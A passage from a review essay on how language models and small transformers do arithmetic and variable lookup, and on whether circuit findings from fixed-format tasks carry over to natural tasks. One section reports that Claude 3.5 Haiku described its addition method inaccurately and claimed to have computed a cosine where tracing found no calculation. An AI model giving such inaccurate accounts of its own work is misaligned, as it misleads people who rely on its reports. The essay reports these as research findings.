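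They found the circuit by patching each attention head and MLP with its activation from a different, randomly chosen problem. In Llama3-8B, the circuit consists of a few heads and most of the MLPs. When they set every other component to its average activation, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the right answer's logit relative to the highest logit. Probes could read the answer only at the last position and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards. So far, their account agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's.

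Nikankin and colleagues then examined individual neurons in the later MLPs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the circuit to work. Many respond to a recognisable pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a single operand, for example when it is even, and pass information to later layers.

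Several rules of this kind can together give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68, and one neuron promotes the numbers from 150 to 180 while another promotes all numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get support from both. A third neuron that promotes the numbers from 140 to 160 then puts the correct answer, 158, ahead. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, because each rule contributes independently of the others.

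A program compared each neuron's activity with a list of such rules and matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. A match had to cover only 60% of the relevant problems, and the researchers drew up the list after looking at the neurons, so this figure doesn't show that the neurons contain nothing else. The ablations are better evidence. Removing all neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. Removing neurons for several rules that fit the same problem had a much larger effect than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit it.

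The researchers also tested why the models make mistakes. Slightly more rules applied to the problems the models got wrong than to those they got right, though the researchers had expected fewer. But the neurons together boosted the right answer somewhat less on these problems. This is close to Kantamneni and Tegmark's explanation of GPT-J's errors, which also places the failure in the last stage, where the model turns what it has computed into logits.

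In saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the rules accumulated gradually from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. At earlier checkpoints, 79% of the rules' contribution came from neurons that the final model still used for the same rule. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that a different mechanism came first and then disappeared, as memorised answers do in grokking. But step 23,000 is the earliest checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic, so their analysis doesn't cover the period in which it learned to add, when such a change would be most likely.

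### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The third account is of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises research on how it adds 36 and 59. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that consists of millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They could then trace which features influenced each other and the answer for a given prompt, in this case `calc: 36+59=`.

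In one large language model, two paths work in parallel to add 36 and 59. The first estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The second works out the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path has a separate step for carrying. The 1 that a person would carry matters only because it makes the rough estimate closer to 95 than to 85.

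The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like one entry in the addition table that children memorize, but schools do not teach the rest of the method. When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This description was wrong. The researchers traced that conversation too and found the same features as for the short prompt. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to learn addition itself without such help.

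In this example, the model explained its method after answering. Steps written before an answer can be part of the calculation, as they were in the networks with scratchpads. When Claude wrote out its steps for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, which the written steps also mention. They found no trace of any calculation when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number. A model's description of its arithmetic is therefore sometimes accurate, but it is not reliable evidence of how the model calculates.

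Anthropic says the tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The largest substitute reproduced the outputs of Claude's MLPs with an error of about 22%. The tracing also leaves out what determines where attention heads read from. The researchers therefore checked parts of the result by changing features in the real model, and these experiments supported the division into two paths.

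### Rotation or rules

These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron might receive a wave with period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5. If the neuron outputs zero whenever the wave is low, it will be active only for sums that end in 5 or a nearby digit. Someone who studied only this neuron would describe it as a rule about last digits. If the wave had a period of 100, the neuron would look like a rule about a range of numbers. Many of the heuristics could therefore be descriptions of how individual neurons respond to the helix.

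Kantamneni and Tegmark's own measurements offer some evidence for this. When they kept about 1% of GPT-J's neurons and set the rest to their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems. It retained roughly 75% of that performance when they replaced the inputs to these neurons with sums of waves in a, b and a + b. Claude's two paths also have counterparts on the helix. The last digit corresponds to the circle with period 10, and the rough estimate corresponds to the size component and the circle with period 100.

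Some important features in Claude respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95 or anything from 950 to 959, and no short list of waves describes them well. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but consider them only one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be one of several methods in the same model. They mainly analysed GPT-J, where the waves fit well, while Nikankin and colleagues mainly analysed Llama3-8B. This difference in models may explain some of the disagreement.

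What remains in dispute is how a model gets from two numbers to properties of their sum. It could use one calculation that works for every pair, as rotation does, or it could have learned many separate cases, such as 6 and 9 giving 5. Most of the interventions so far don't distinguish between these two possibilities:

| Intervention | If the model adds by rotation | If the model uses separate rules | Result |
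|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an operand's vector with the helix formula | The answer survives | The answer survives if the rules depend only on size and remainders | 86% of the full effect in GPT-J |
| Remove neurons that respond to the given problem | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy near zero in Pythia-6.9B after removing 25 per layer |
| Remove the neurons for one pattern and test other problems | The damage spreads to many problems | The damage stays within the pattern | More damage within the pattern, on average |

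The third intervention comes closest to a decisive test, but an average over broad patterns is too coarse. A researcher could run a sharper version on last digits by removing the neurons that matter most for 6 and 9 and measuring the errors for all 100 pairs of last digits. If the model has learned a table, nearly all errors should be in problems whose last digits are 6 and 9. If it rotates, the errors should spread across the 100 pairs in a regular pattern, because every neuron on the period-10 circle contributes to every sum.

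The experiment on Claude most similar to this one supports the table. When the researchers switched off the feature for 6 and 9 and switched on the one for 9 and 9, the last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8. But they found these features with a method that selects for rarely active parts, which makes table entries much easier to find than waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark's method, which fits waves, has the opposite bias. An experiment directly on the neurons, without first choosing features, would be more convincing than either.

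The word "heuristic" can mislead here. In the small networks, each neuron also looks like a separate rule on its own, but together the neurons add pairs that were missing from the training data, which requires a general method. Nobody can run this test on GPT-J or Claude, because their training text probably contained most sums of two-digit numbers, many of them repeatedly.

Drawing on work of this kind, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that simple heuristics and more principled mechanisms exist side by side in the same model, so it makes more sense to ask which of them handles a given task than to classify the model as a whole. The evidence on addition fits this view. GPT-J clearly stores numbers in a regular form that suits rotation and has neurons that behave like simple rules, but no study has isolated the step that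 would show whether it has a general method.

### Looking up values and chaining steps

*Assign and Add* requires the network to look up a value before it can add. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies and colleagues (2023) searched for the components that do this lookup in LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model. They narrowed it down to nine of the model's 1,600 attention heads and one MLP, which retrieve the values of variables in several arithmetic tasks. LLaMA-13B thus relies mainly on attention for this step, as the *Assign and Add* network does.

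In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2024) studied how a pretrained model records which things belong together. If a text says that Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand, the model adds one vector to its representation of Alice and a corresponding one to its representation of France, and uses a different pair for Bob and Thailand. Changing these binding vectors changes which country the model gives for each person. The vectors serve the same purpose as the labels in *Assign and Add*.

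In *Assign and Add*, the label is a transformed version of the letter, so f has the same label in every problem. A binding vector, by contrast, doesn't depend on the name and only marks a person and a country as members of the same pair. This is closer to the network of Tang and colleagues, which labels colours by their place in an example. A small set of reusable markers may suit a language model better because it can't have a well-trained label for every name it might encounter, whereas the network in *Assign and Add* has only 12 letters to label.

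There is also evidence that pretrained models follow chains of more than one hop. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activates features for Texas and then features for Austin. Anthropic reports that replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model relies on the intermediate step. But Claude learned the facts about Dallas and Texas in training, while Wu and colleagues' network reads every link of its chain in the input, so success at one task doesn't imply success at the other.

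Claude also combines arithmetic steps within a single pass. Given `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, it answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, as they would if the problem ended there. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also feed into that multiplication. The network in *Assign and Add* never has to do this, because its sum is always the final answer.

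These studies have not found a counterpart in large language models to the relational rules that Todd and colleagues found. Todd and colleagues point out that language models can rely on what their embeddings already store about a token, for example that 108 is even. Numbers in ordinary text nearly always keep their meaning, so a pretrained model rarely needs to infer it from examples. This does not settle whether the model could do so if the input required it.

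### How similar the test problems are

Most of this evidence comes from prompts that closely resemble the fixed-format tasks. For example, `226-68=` has the same layout as the problems that Power and colleagues used. In all three studies of addition, the researchers varied only the numbers in the main prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, as one would with a small network. The agreement between small and large models is therefore partly due to the similarity of the problems they were given.

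The choice of prompts also favours clean results. Kantamneni and Tegmark first tried `a+b=` alone, but added an instruction for their analysis because the models did significantly better with it. Like Nikankin and colleagues, they then ran their patching experiments only on problems that the model got right. This reduces noise, but the resulting circuits only describe how the models add when they answer correctly.

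Single-token numbers matter even more, because with them a model never has to line up digits or write an answer in several steps. These studies therefore can't show whether it would use the carry circuits from the section on digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B splits every number into digits, so it must do something in addition to rotation. Even in GPT-J, the component for size breaks off at 100, which suggests that the model stores three-digit numbers differently. Almost half of the 10,000 sums in the experiment are 100 or more, so the helix GPT-J builds for an answer may differ from the one it uses for an operand.

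The largest model of known size in these studies is Llama3-70B. Removing neurons by rule had similar effects in this model and in the smaller ones, so the heuristics are not limited to models with six to eight billion parameters. However, all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about the much more capable systems of 2026.

The best evidence from text outside fixed formats comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers searched ordinary documents for places where the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, and many contained no plus sign. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature was also active in a table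 of astronomical measurements. Earlier observations in the table had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and the model predicted that one beginning at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

The *Polymer* experiment shows that the model can use part of its addition circuit in a sentence that wasn't written as an arithmetic problem. The examples come from a search for places where the feature was active, so they can't show how often the model adds this way in ordinary text, or what it does when the feature is inactive. Before adding, the model also has to recognise that it should add the volume number to the founding year, and the researchers leave open how it does that. A fixed-format task doesn't require this step, because the template always shows that the problem is addition.

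## How far results on these tasks predict behaviour on natural tasks

An explanation of how a small network adds can lead readers to at least four different conclusions about natural tasks:

- A language model uses the same circuit when someone rewords the problem.
- Anyone who knows the mechanism can predict the model's answers to new kinds of input.
- If a small network can't do something, larger systems can't either.
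- A change in design that helps on synthetic tasks also helps on ordinary text.

These claims are largely independent, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

### Whether one circuit covers a reworded problem

Circuit studies usually collect prompts for one task, search for one circuit, and treat it as the model's method for that task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of research to the hypothesis that networks generalise because they share computation across inputs. If that is right, a circuit found with `10 + 50 =` should also explain how the model adds in other formats.

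Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four tasks were addition with single-token numbers, working out which of two people receives a gift, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, a version of variable lookup in words, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains.

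For each task, they wrote variants that changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the relation between question and answer. There were 32 variants in all, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. A circuit consisted of the 5% of connections between components with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They then took pairs of variants and checked whether the circuit from one was about as faithful on the other as that variant's own circuit. These are the results for 136 pairs, with each model counted separately:

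| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the gift | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Even a small change to a task can make a circuit much less faithful. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, although the layout was the same and only the slot asked about had changed. Circuits for neighbouring slots shared 60% to 76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and eighth shared 41%.

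Addition did better, but five pairs from one model are little evidence. In one comparison, a circuit for adding three numbers also covered adding two, but not the reverse. This is unsurprising, since adding three numbers includes adding two.

The results show that a circuit found on one template may not cover the whole task. They don't mean that a model has a separate algorithm for each wording. Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some of the one-way pairs may involve only small losses. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

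A circuit with a high faithfulness score can still combine several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding prompts in equal parts, the usual method found a single circuit that scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Circuits found separately for each task scored 0.92 on addition and 0.60 on entity binding, but the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, where an empty circuit would score 0. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two separate ones. The same could be true of a faithful circuit for a varied set of word problems.

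Rewording affects small networks and language models differently. Tang and colleagues' small network dropped to chance when the function symbol moved to the front, because it had only seen one order. Rai and colleagues studied language models, using only tasks that each model solved reasonably well. For many pairs of variants, the model could solve both, but the explanation of how it solved one did not hold for the other.

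### Whether a mechanism predicts answers to unseen inputs

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Some small arithmetic networks meet this standard within their own format. Quirke and Barez found a circuit that reads three columns of digits, and from it one can correctly predict that the network will perform poorly when a carry has to pass through two columns that sum to 9. Such predictions rely on a detailed account of the mechanism, which researchers rarely have for a language model.

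Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether a rougher description would be enough. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One is to check that there are as many opening as closing brackets, and the other is to check that the brackets are properly nested:

| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Use |
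|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Yes | Yes | Training, labelled true |
| `(()((` | No | No | Training, labelled false |
| `())(` | Yes | No | Only for testing |

The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of heads, weight decay, random starting weights and order of training examples. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they had trained on. On the test-only strings, many networks clearly followed one of the two rules. A small third group used only the first bracket, which would have caused many mistakes on familiar strings. All the networks in this group had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the shortcut early and later suppressed it on familiar strings without removing it. The line-1 shortcut in Wu and colleagues' network also survived training and caused errors on programs of unfamiliar length.

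To predict which rule a network would follow, researchers looked at its attention on familiar strings. In some heads, attention from the last position separated places where more brackets had been closed than opened from all other places. Such places exist only in strings that are not properly nested. Networks with at least one of these heads usually followed the nesting rule on the test-only strings.

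The approach also worked for 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the network must move "does" to the front. It can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different answers when a subordinate clause comes before the main clause's auxiliary. In those sentences, networks with a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary tended to choose the right one.

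The heads that predicted the nesting rule did not necessarily implement it. Li and colleagues replaced the attention in every head with equal attention to all earlier tokens. As expected, networks with heads that always attended to places with too many closing brackets got worse at the nesting rule. But most networks with predictive heads had a different type, which attended to those places only if the last token was also in such a place. Networks that showed this pattern on the test-only strings got better at the rule without it, so the pattern predicted the rule but worked against it.

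The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly mattered. This is a problem for circuits found within a single template, because a component that seems unimportant there may have a large effect on other inputs. Some heads also behaved differently on the test-only strings, where a quarter of the heads of the more common type attended consistently to places with too many closing brackets.

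The study shows that researchers can sometimes predict behaviour without a correct causal explanation. But the method relied on comparing many networks and on knowing the candidate rules in advance. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large language model, and natural tasks don't have a known list of candidate rules. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real-world models. A similar experiment on *Assign and Add* could measure how strongly different networks rely on the operands' positions, then test whether this predicts their errors when the question's position changes.

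### Whether a small network's failure limits larger systems

Many results on fixed-format tasks, including the limits on how many hops a network can follow, concern a single pass through the layers. They don't apply in the same way to a model that writes out intermediate results.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, notes that written steps turn a question with many hops into a series of one-hop lookups. The number of internal steps also multiplies with the number of written steps. In the paper's example, a model that can do four steps internally and writes out eight can cover 32.

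A model that writes out its steps can still make errors. If each of 32 written steps is right 99% of the time, and the model never corrects a mistake, the whole chain is right only about 72% of the time. A small network's failure to follow four hops in one pass therefore doesn't show what a system that writes out its steps can do. That system's performance depends more on how reliably it chooses and carries out each step.

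Tools remove some of the remaining limits, since a system that passes a sum to a Python program gets the right answer even if the underlying model can't. Allen-Zhu mentions that Llama3-70B gets 452352 + 547647 wrong. Every column adds up to 9, and runs of such columns are difficult for small networks too. Allen-Zhu attributes these errors to limited training data and considers them a poor guide to an architecture's quality.

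Results also depend on how a network is trained. Bai and colleagues' network failed at long multiplication until they changed its training, so its initial failure was not due to a limit of the architecture. A mathematical proof can establish such a limit, as some do for the number of hops in one pass, but only under its assumptions.

A small network sometimes succeeds where a much larger one fails. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), a later part of the same series, tested language models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens of web text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, matched each of them with a new person of the same age, and ended with a question about when one of the new people was born. The transformers with eight billion parameters were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years. Every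 smaller model scored close to chance. All of the models were nearly perfect when the prompt included the answer directly.

Wu and colleagues' much smaller network solved nearly all its programs, which needed up to four hops, most likely because it was trained on examples of exactly this skill. Allen-Zhu's models had been trained only to predict web text, and they had to answer immediately, without worked examples or written steps. Their failure doesn't rule out success with written steps or further training. But it does show that a small network's success is evidence of what an architecture can learn from suitable examples, not of what a language model has learned from ordinary text.

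### Altered word problems

School word problems are among the closest natural counterparts to fixed-format arithmetic. GSM8K, a widely used collection, contains about 8,500 of them. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of these problems into templates with variable names and numbers, which makes each template a fixed-format task in words.

According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%. They concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Other researchers found similar weaknesses, including a drop of more than 30% after a problem's sentences were reordered.

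Later work suggests that conclusion is too broad. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic with significance tests. For five models, it found no significant effect of varying the problems in any prompt format it tested. It covered only openly available models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none of the most recent ones. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested newer models, and all of them did worse on the altered problems. But some of those problems require one or two extra reasoning steps, which makes them harder.

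The most recent of these studies, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), altered the same 100 problems in several ways and at several strengths. The stronger models coped well with most changes to format and wording, so results from 2024 do not reliably predict how current models handle rewording. The stronger models still did very badly on word problems they should have declined to answer, especially those with impossible premises.

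Standard fixed-format tasks can't expose that weakness because every problem in them has an answer. If the network in *Assign and Add* received `+ f 19 =` with no value for f, it would still output a token, since it has no way to abstain.

Templates also make it easier to ignore irrelevant information. In *Assign and Add*, an irrelevant assignment has a different letter from the operand, so a network can exclude it by matching letters. Consider instead a word problem in which five of Ann's apples are smaller than the rest and the question is how many apples she has. The 5 also refers to apples, and only the meaning of the sentence makes it irrelevant. A network that reliably ignores unused variables may therefore have no mechanism for ignoring unused facts. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* investigates which parts of a language model cause it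 to fail to ignore such facts. Earlier studies could not determine this because they measured only the answers.

Solving a word problem involves both setting up the calculation and carrying it out. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) proposes separate tests for the two. Applied to a simple problem, they would look roughly like this:

| Test | Input | Expected output |
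|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | Ann has 17 apples and picks 19 more. How many does she have? | 36 |
| Setting up, with symbols | Ann has x apples and picks y more. How many does she have? | x + y |
| Setting up, with numbers | Ann has 17 apples and picks 19 more. How many does she have? | 17 + 19 |
| Calculating | 17 + 19 | 36 |

Most fixed-format arithmetic tasks correspond to the last row. *Assign and Add* also includes variable lookup, but the template still specifies the operation and its operands.

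For school word problems, setting up the calculation may now be a more important source of errors than carrying it out. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of solving GSM-Symbolic problems and found that having the model write a program was the least robust. The program calculates correctly, but it calculates the wrong thing if the model has set up the problem wrongly. A model that reasons in words may still correct the mistake, and it handles arithmetic at this level reliably anyway. If most errors do come from the setup, even a complete explanation of how a model adds would not explain most of its mistakes on these problems.

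A synthetic task can also require the model to set up the calculation. Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues created iGSM, a generator of word problems modelled on GSM8K. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports their estimate that it can produce more than 90 trillion solution templates, not counting differences in numbers, names, wording, sentence order or irrelevant quantities. The generator also controls how many steps a solution needs, so researchers can train a model on short problems and test it on longer ones.

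Like the simpler generators, iGSM keeps the full calculation behind every problem, so a program can check each step the model writes, not only the final answer. This makes iGSM a useful middle ground between equations and natural problems. But iGSM builds every problem from relations its designers put into the generator, so it doesn't test whether a model can interpret a situation they didn't anticipate.

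### Whether a better design on synthetic tasks is better elsewhere

Allen-Zhu makes perhaps the strongest case for synthetic tasks, but for comparing architectures rather than finding circuits. University researchers often compare designs by training models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. Allen-Zhu found that changing only the random initialization or the order of the data could shift accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points at this scale, so a real improvement of 2 points would be hard to detect. The models also fail at two-hop questions, so researchers can't use these comparisons to tell which design is better at harder ones.

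Allen-Zhu therefore trained small models on five synthetic tasks, each meant to isolate one skill, and compared this approach to the frictionless planes of physics. One of them, Mano, is fixed-format arithmetic. It presents expressions such as

`+ * a b − c d`

which stands for (a × b) + (c − d), modulo 23. The model has to evaluate expressions of up to 10, 13 or 16 operations, depending on the version, without writing any steps. Another task, Depo, requires following a chain for up to 16 hops.

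Allen-Zhu's argument for testing architectures on synthetic tasks covers only tasks that meet certain criteria, which exclude many of the tasks used in circuits research. A task should need many layers, which rules out copying and simple lookup. It should involve a skill useful outside the laboratory and not better left to a tool, which rules out adding long numbers. It should also not focus on length generalisation, which varies too much between training runs. *Assign and Add* would probably count as too shallow, because it needs one lookup per operand and one sum.

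The main design to come out of this work is the Canon layer, which gives each position direct access to the vectors of its neighbours:

`h′(t) = h(t) + w₀h(t) + w₁h(t−1) + w₂h(t−2) + w₃h(t−3)`

Here h(t) is the vector at position t, and the layer learns a separate set of weights w for each entry of the vector. In *Assign and Add*, the network's first attention layer copies the letter f to the neighbouring 17. A Canon layer could do this directly. On the synthetic tasks, Canon layers increased the number of hops a transformer could follow by 200% to 400% and the length of the arithmetic expressions it could solve by 30%.

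With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of real text, the improvement was not clearly visible. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with up to eight billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. Some were linear models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size. Several predictions from the small models held up:

| Prediction from models with under 100 million parameters | At 100 billion tokens | At 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
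|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, a simple linear model matches a more complex one | Differences within noise | Confirmed, up to 8 billion parameters |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving facts from the input | Gap visible, but less convincing | Confirmed |
| Linear models learn multi-hop lookup more slowly | All models fail | No model reliably beats guessing |

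The last prediction remains untested, since comparing models that all fail can't show which learns faster. The gains in the first row are consistent. At every model size, the worst transformer with Canon layers averaged higher on 13 standard benchmarks than the best one without them. At eight billion parameters, a transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving.

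The direction of the effect carried over to natural tasks better than its size. Canon layers multiplied the number of hops models could handle on synthetic tasks, but raised the average benchmark score by only 0.8 to 1.5 points. The direction sometimes reversed, as when adding the layers to Mamba2, a linear model, lowered its MMLU score by 2 to 3 points at 1.3 billion parameters.

Allen-Zhu conducted both studies alone and was testing his own design, so an independent replication would be more informative than another run like his. The large runs used different learning rates but the same random seed. The transformers with Canon layers also used a modified position encoding, so the gains reflect both changes together. The large runs used both more and better text, so Allen-Zhu can't say which made the gains visible.

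Allen-Zhu lists two much larger models from other groups, Inkling and Marin, that include short-range connections similar to Canon layers. But such connections are older than Canon layers, and the groups may have adopted them for other reasons, so their adoption doesn't test the predictions from the synthetic tasks.

Even if the results hold up, they concern how quickly different architectures learn. A Canon layer can improve both a small network and a language model even if the two use different circuits. Someone trying to explain a language model's answer needs to know which circuit it uses, though a developer choosing an architecture may not.

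Synthetic data can also be used for training, but it can be a poor substitute for natural text. In *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025) trained networks with eight million parameters on sequences of matching brackets, then adapted part of each network to simple English. They measured how strongly the networks preferred right answers to wrong ones in fill-in-the-gap questions. The best adapted network scored 0.23, compared with 0.44 for a network of the same size trained only on English. The comparison favours the second network, because all its layers were trained on English. Bracket languages with more structure led to slightly higher scores, but both the adapted networks and those trained only on English showed almost no ability on questions about quantities.

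### When a mechanistic claim should carry over

Claims often rest on only a few trained networks. Exoo and colleagues analysed the weights of one network in detail, as did Nanda and colleagues. Even researchers who study many networks may disagree about whether those networks share an algorithm, as the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza shows. Training more networks is a practical way to address the small samples, since each takes little compute. Li and colleagues trained 15 for each combination of settings, and so found that networks with the same accuracy on familiar strings could follow different rules.

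Small vocabularies can favour mechanisms that would not scale, such as the separate label for each letter in *Assign and Add*. One version of Depo addresses this by spelling each name with five to seven tokens, so the model has to recognise combinations of tokens instead of single ones. Its alphabet has only four tokens, but they can spell many names.

The objection that researchers choose tasks they expect to be able to explain is harder to answer. If current tools work best on regular, low-dimensional calculations, success on modular addition is weak evidence of how well they would work on less regular ones. Allen-Zhu's comparison with physics only partly answers this objection. A physicist can calculate motion on a frictionless plane and then add friction using a known formula. There is no similar formula for adding ordinary language to a template, so each claim that a result extends to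 natural tasks needs its own test.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes a way to make such claims more precise. Researchers often say that two models have "the same" circuit without specifying what has to match. Trott distinguishes five possibilities:

| Basis of comparison | What the circuits share |
|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job |
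| Development | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Position | They are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth |
| Relations | They connect to other components in similar ways |
| Configuration | They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations |

The shared function is the only strictly necessary similarity, but others make it more plausible that the mechanism is the same. One objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in every new model, so nobody will need to generalise from one model to another. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how those circuits resemble each other.

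Trott expects a mechanism to recur if its function is close to the tokens themselves and helps the model predict the next token. A mechanism is also more likely to recur if it can extend from exact repetitions to more abstract similarities. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and retrieve what followed it, meet these conditions. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes.

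To try out the framework, Trott examined heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds per size. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, in models of all four sizes, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in larger ones. The layer they appeared in varied much more, even between models that differed only in their random seed. Their early appearance would therefore generalise across these models, but their location in a specific layer, such as layer 3, would not. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the output.

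Trott's criteria give different predictions for different parts of the *Assign and Add* circuit. The first-layer attention from a number to the letter before it resembles the heads in the Pythia models and is useful for ordinary text, so a language model could well have something similar. The preference for operands at positions 13 and 14 is useful only because of the template, so there is no reason to expect it elsewhere. The criteria draw on induction heads, which researchers already knew to be widespread, so they still need to be tested on a mechanism that nobody has yet looked for in other models.
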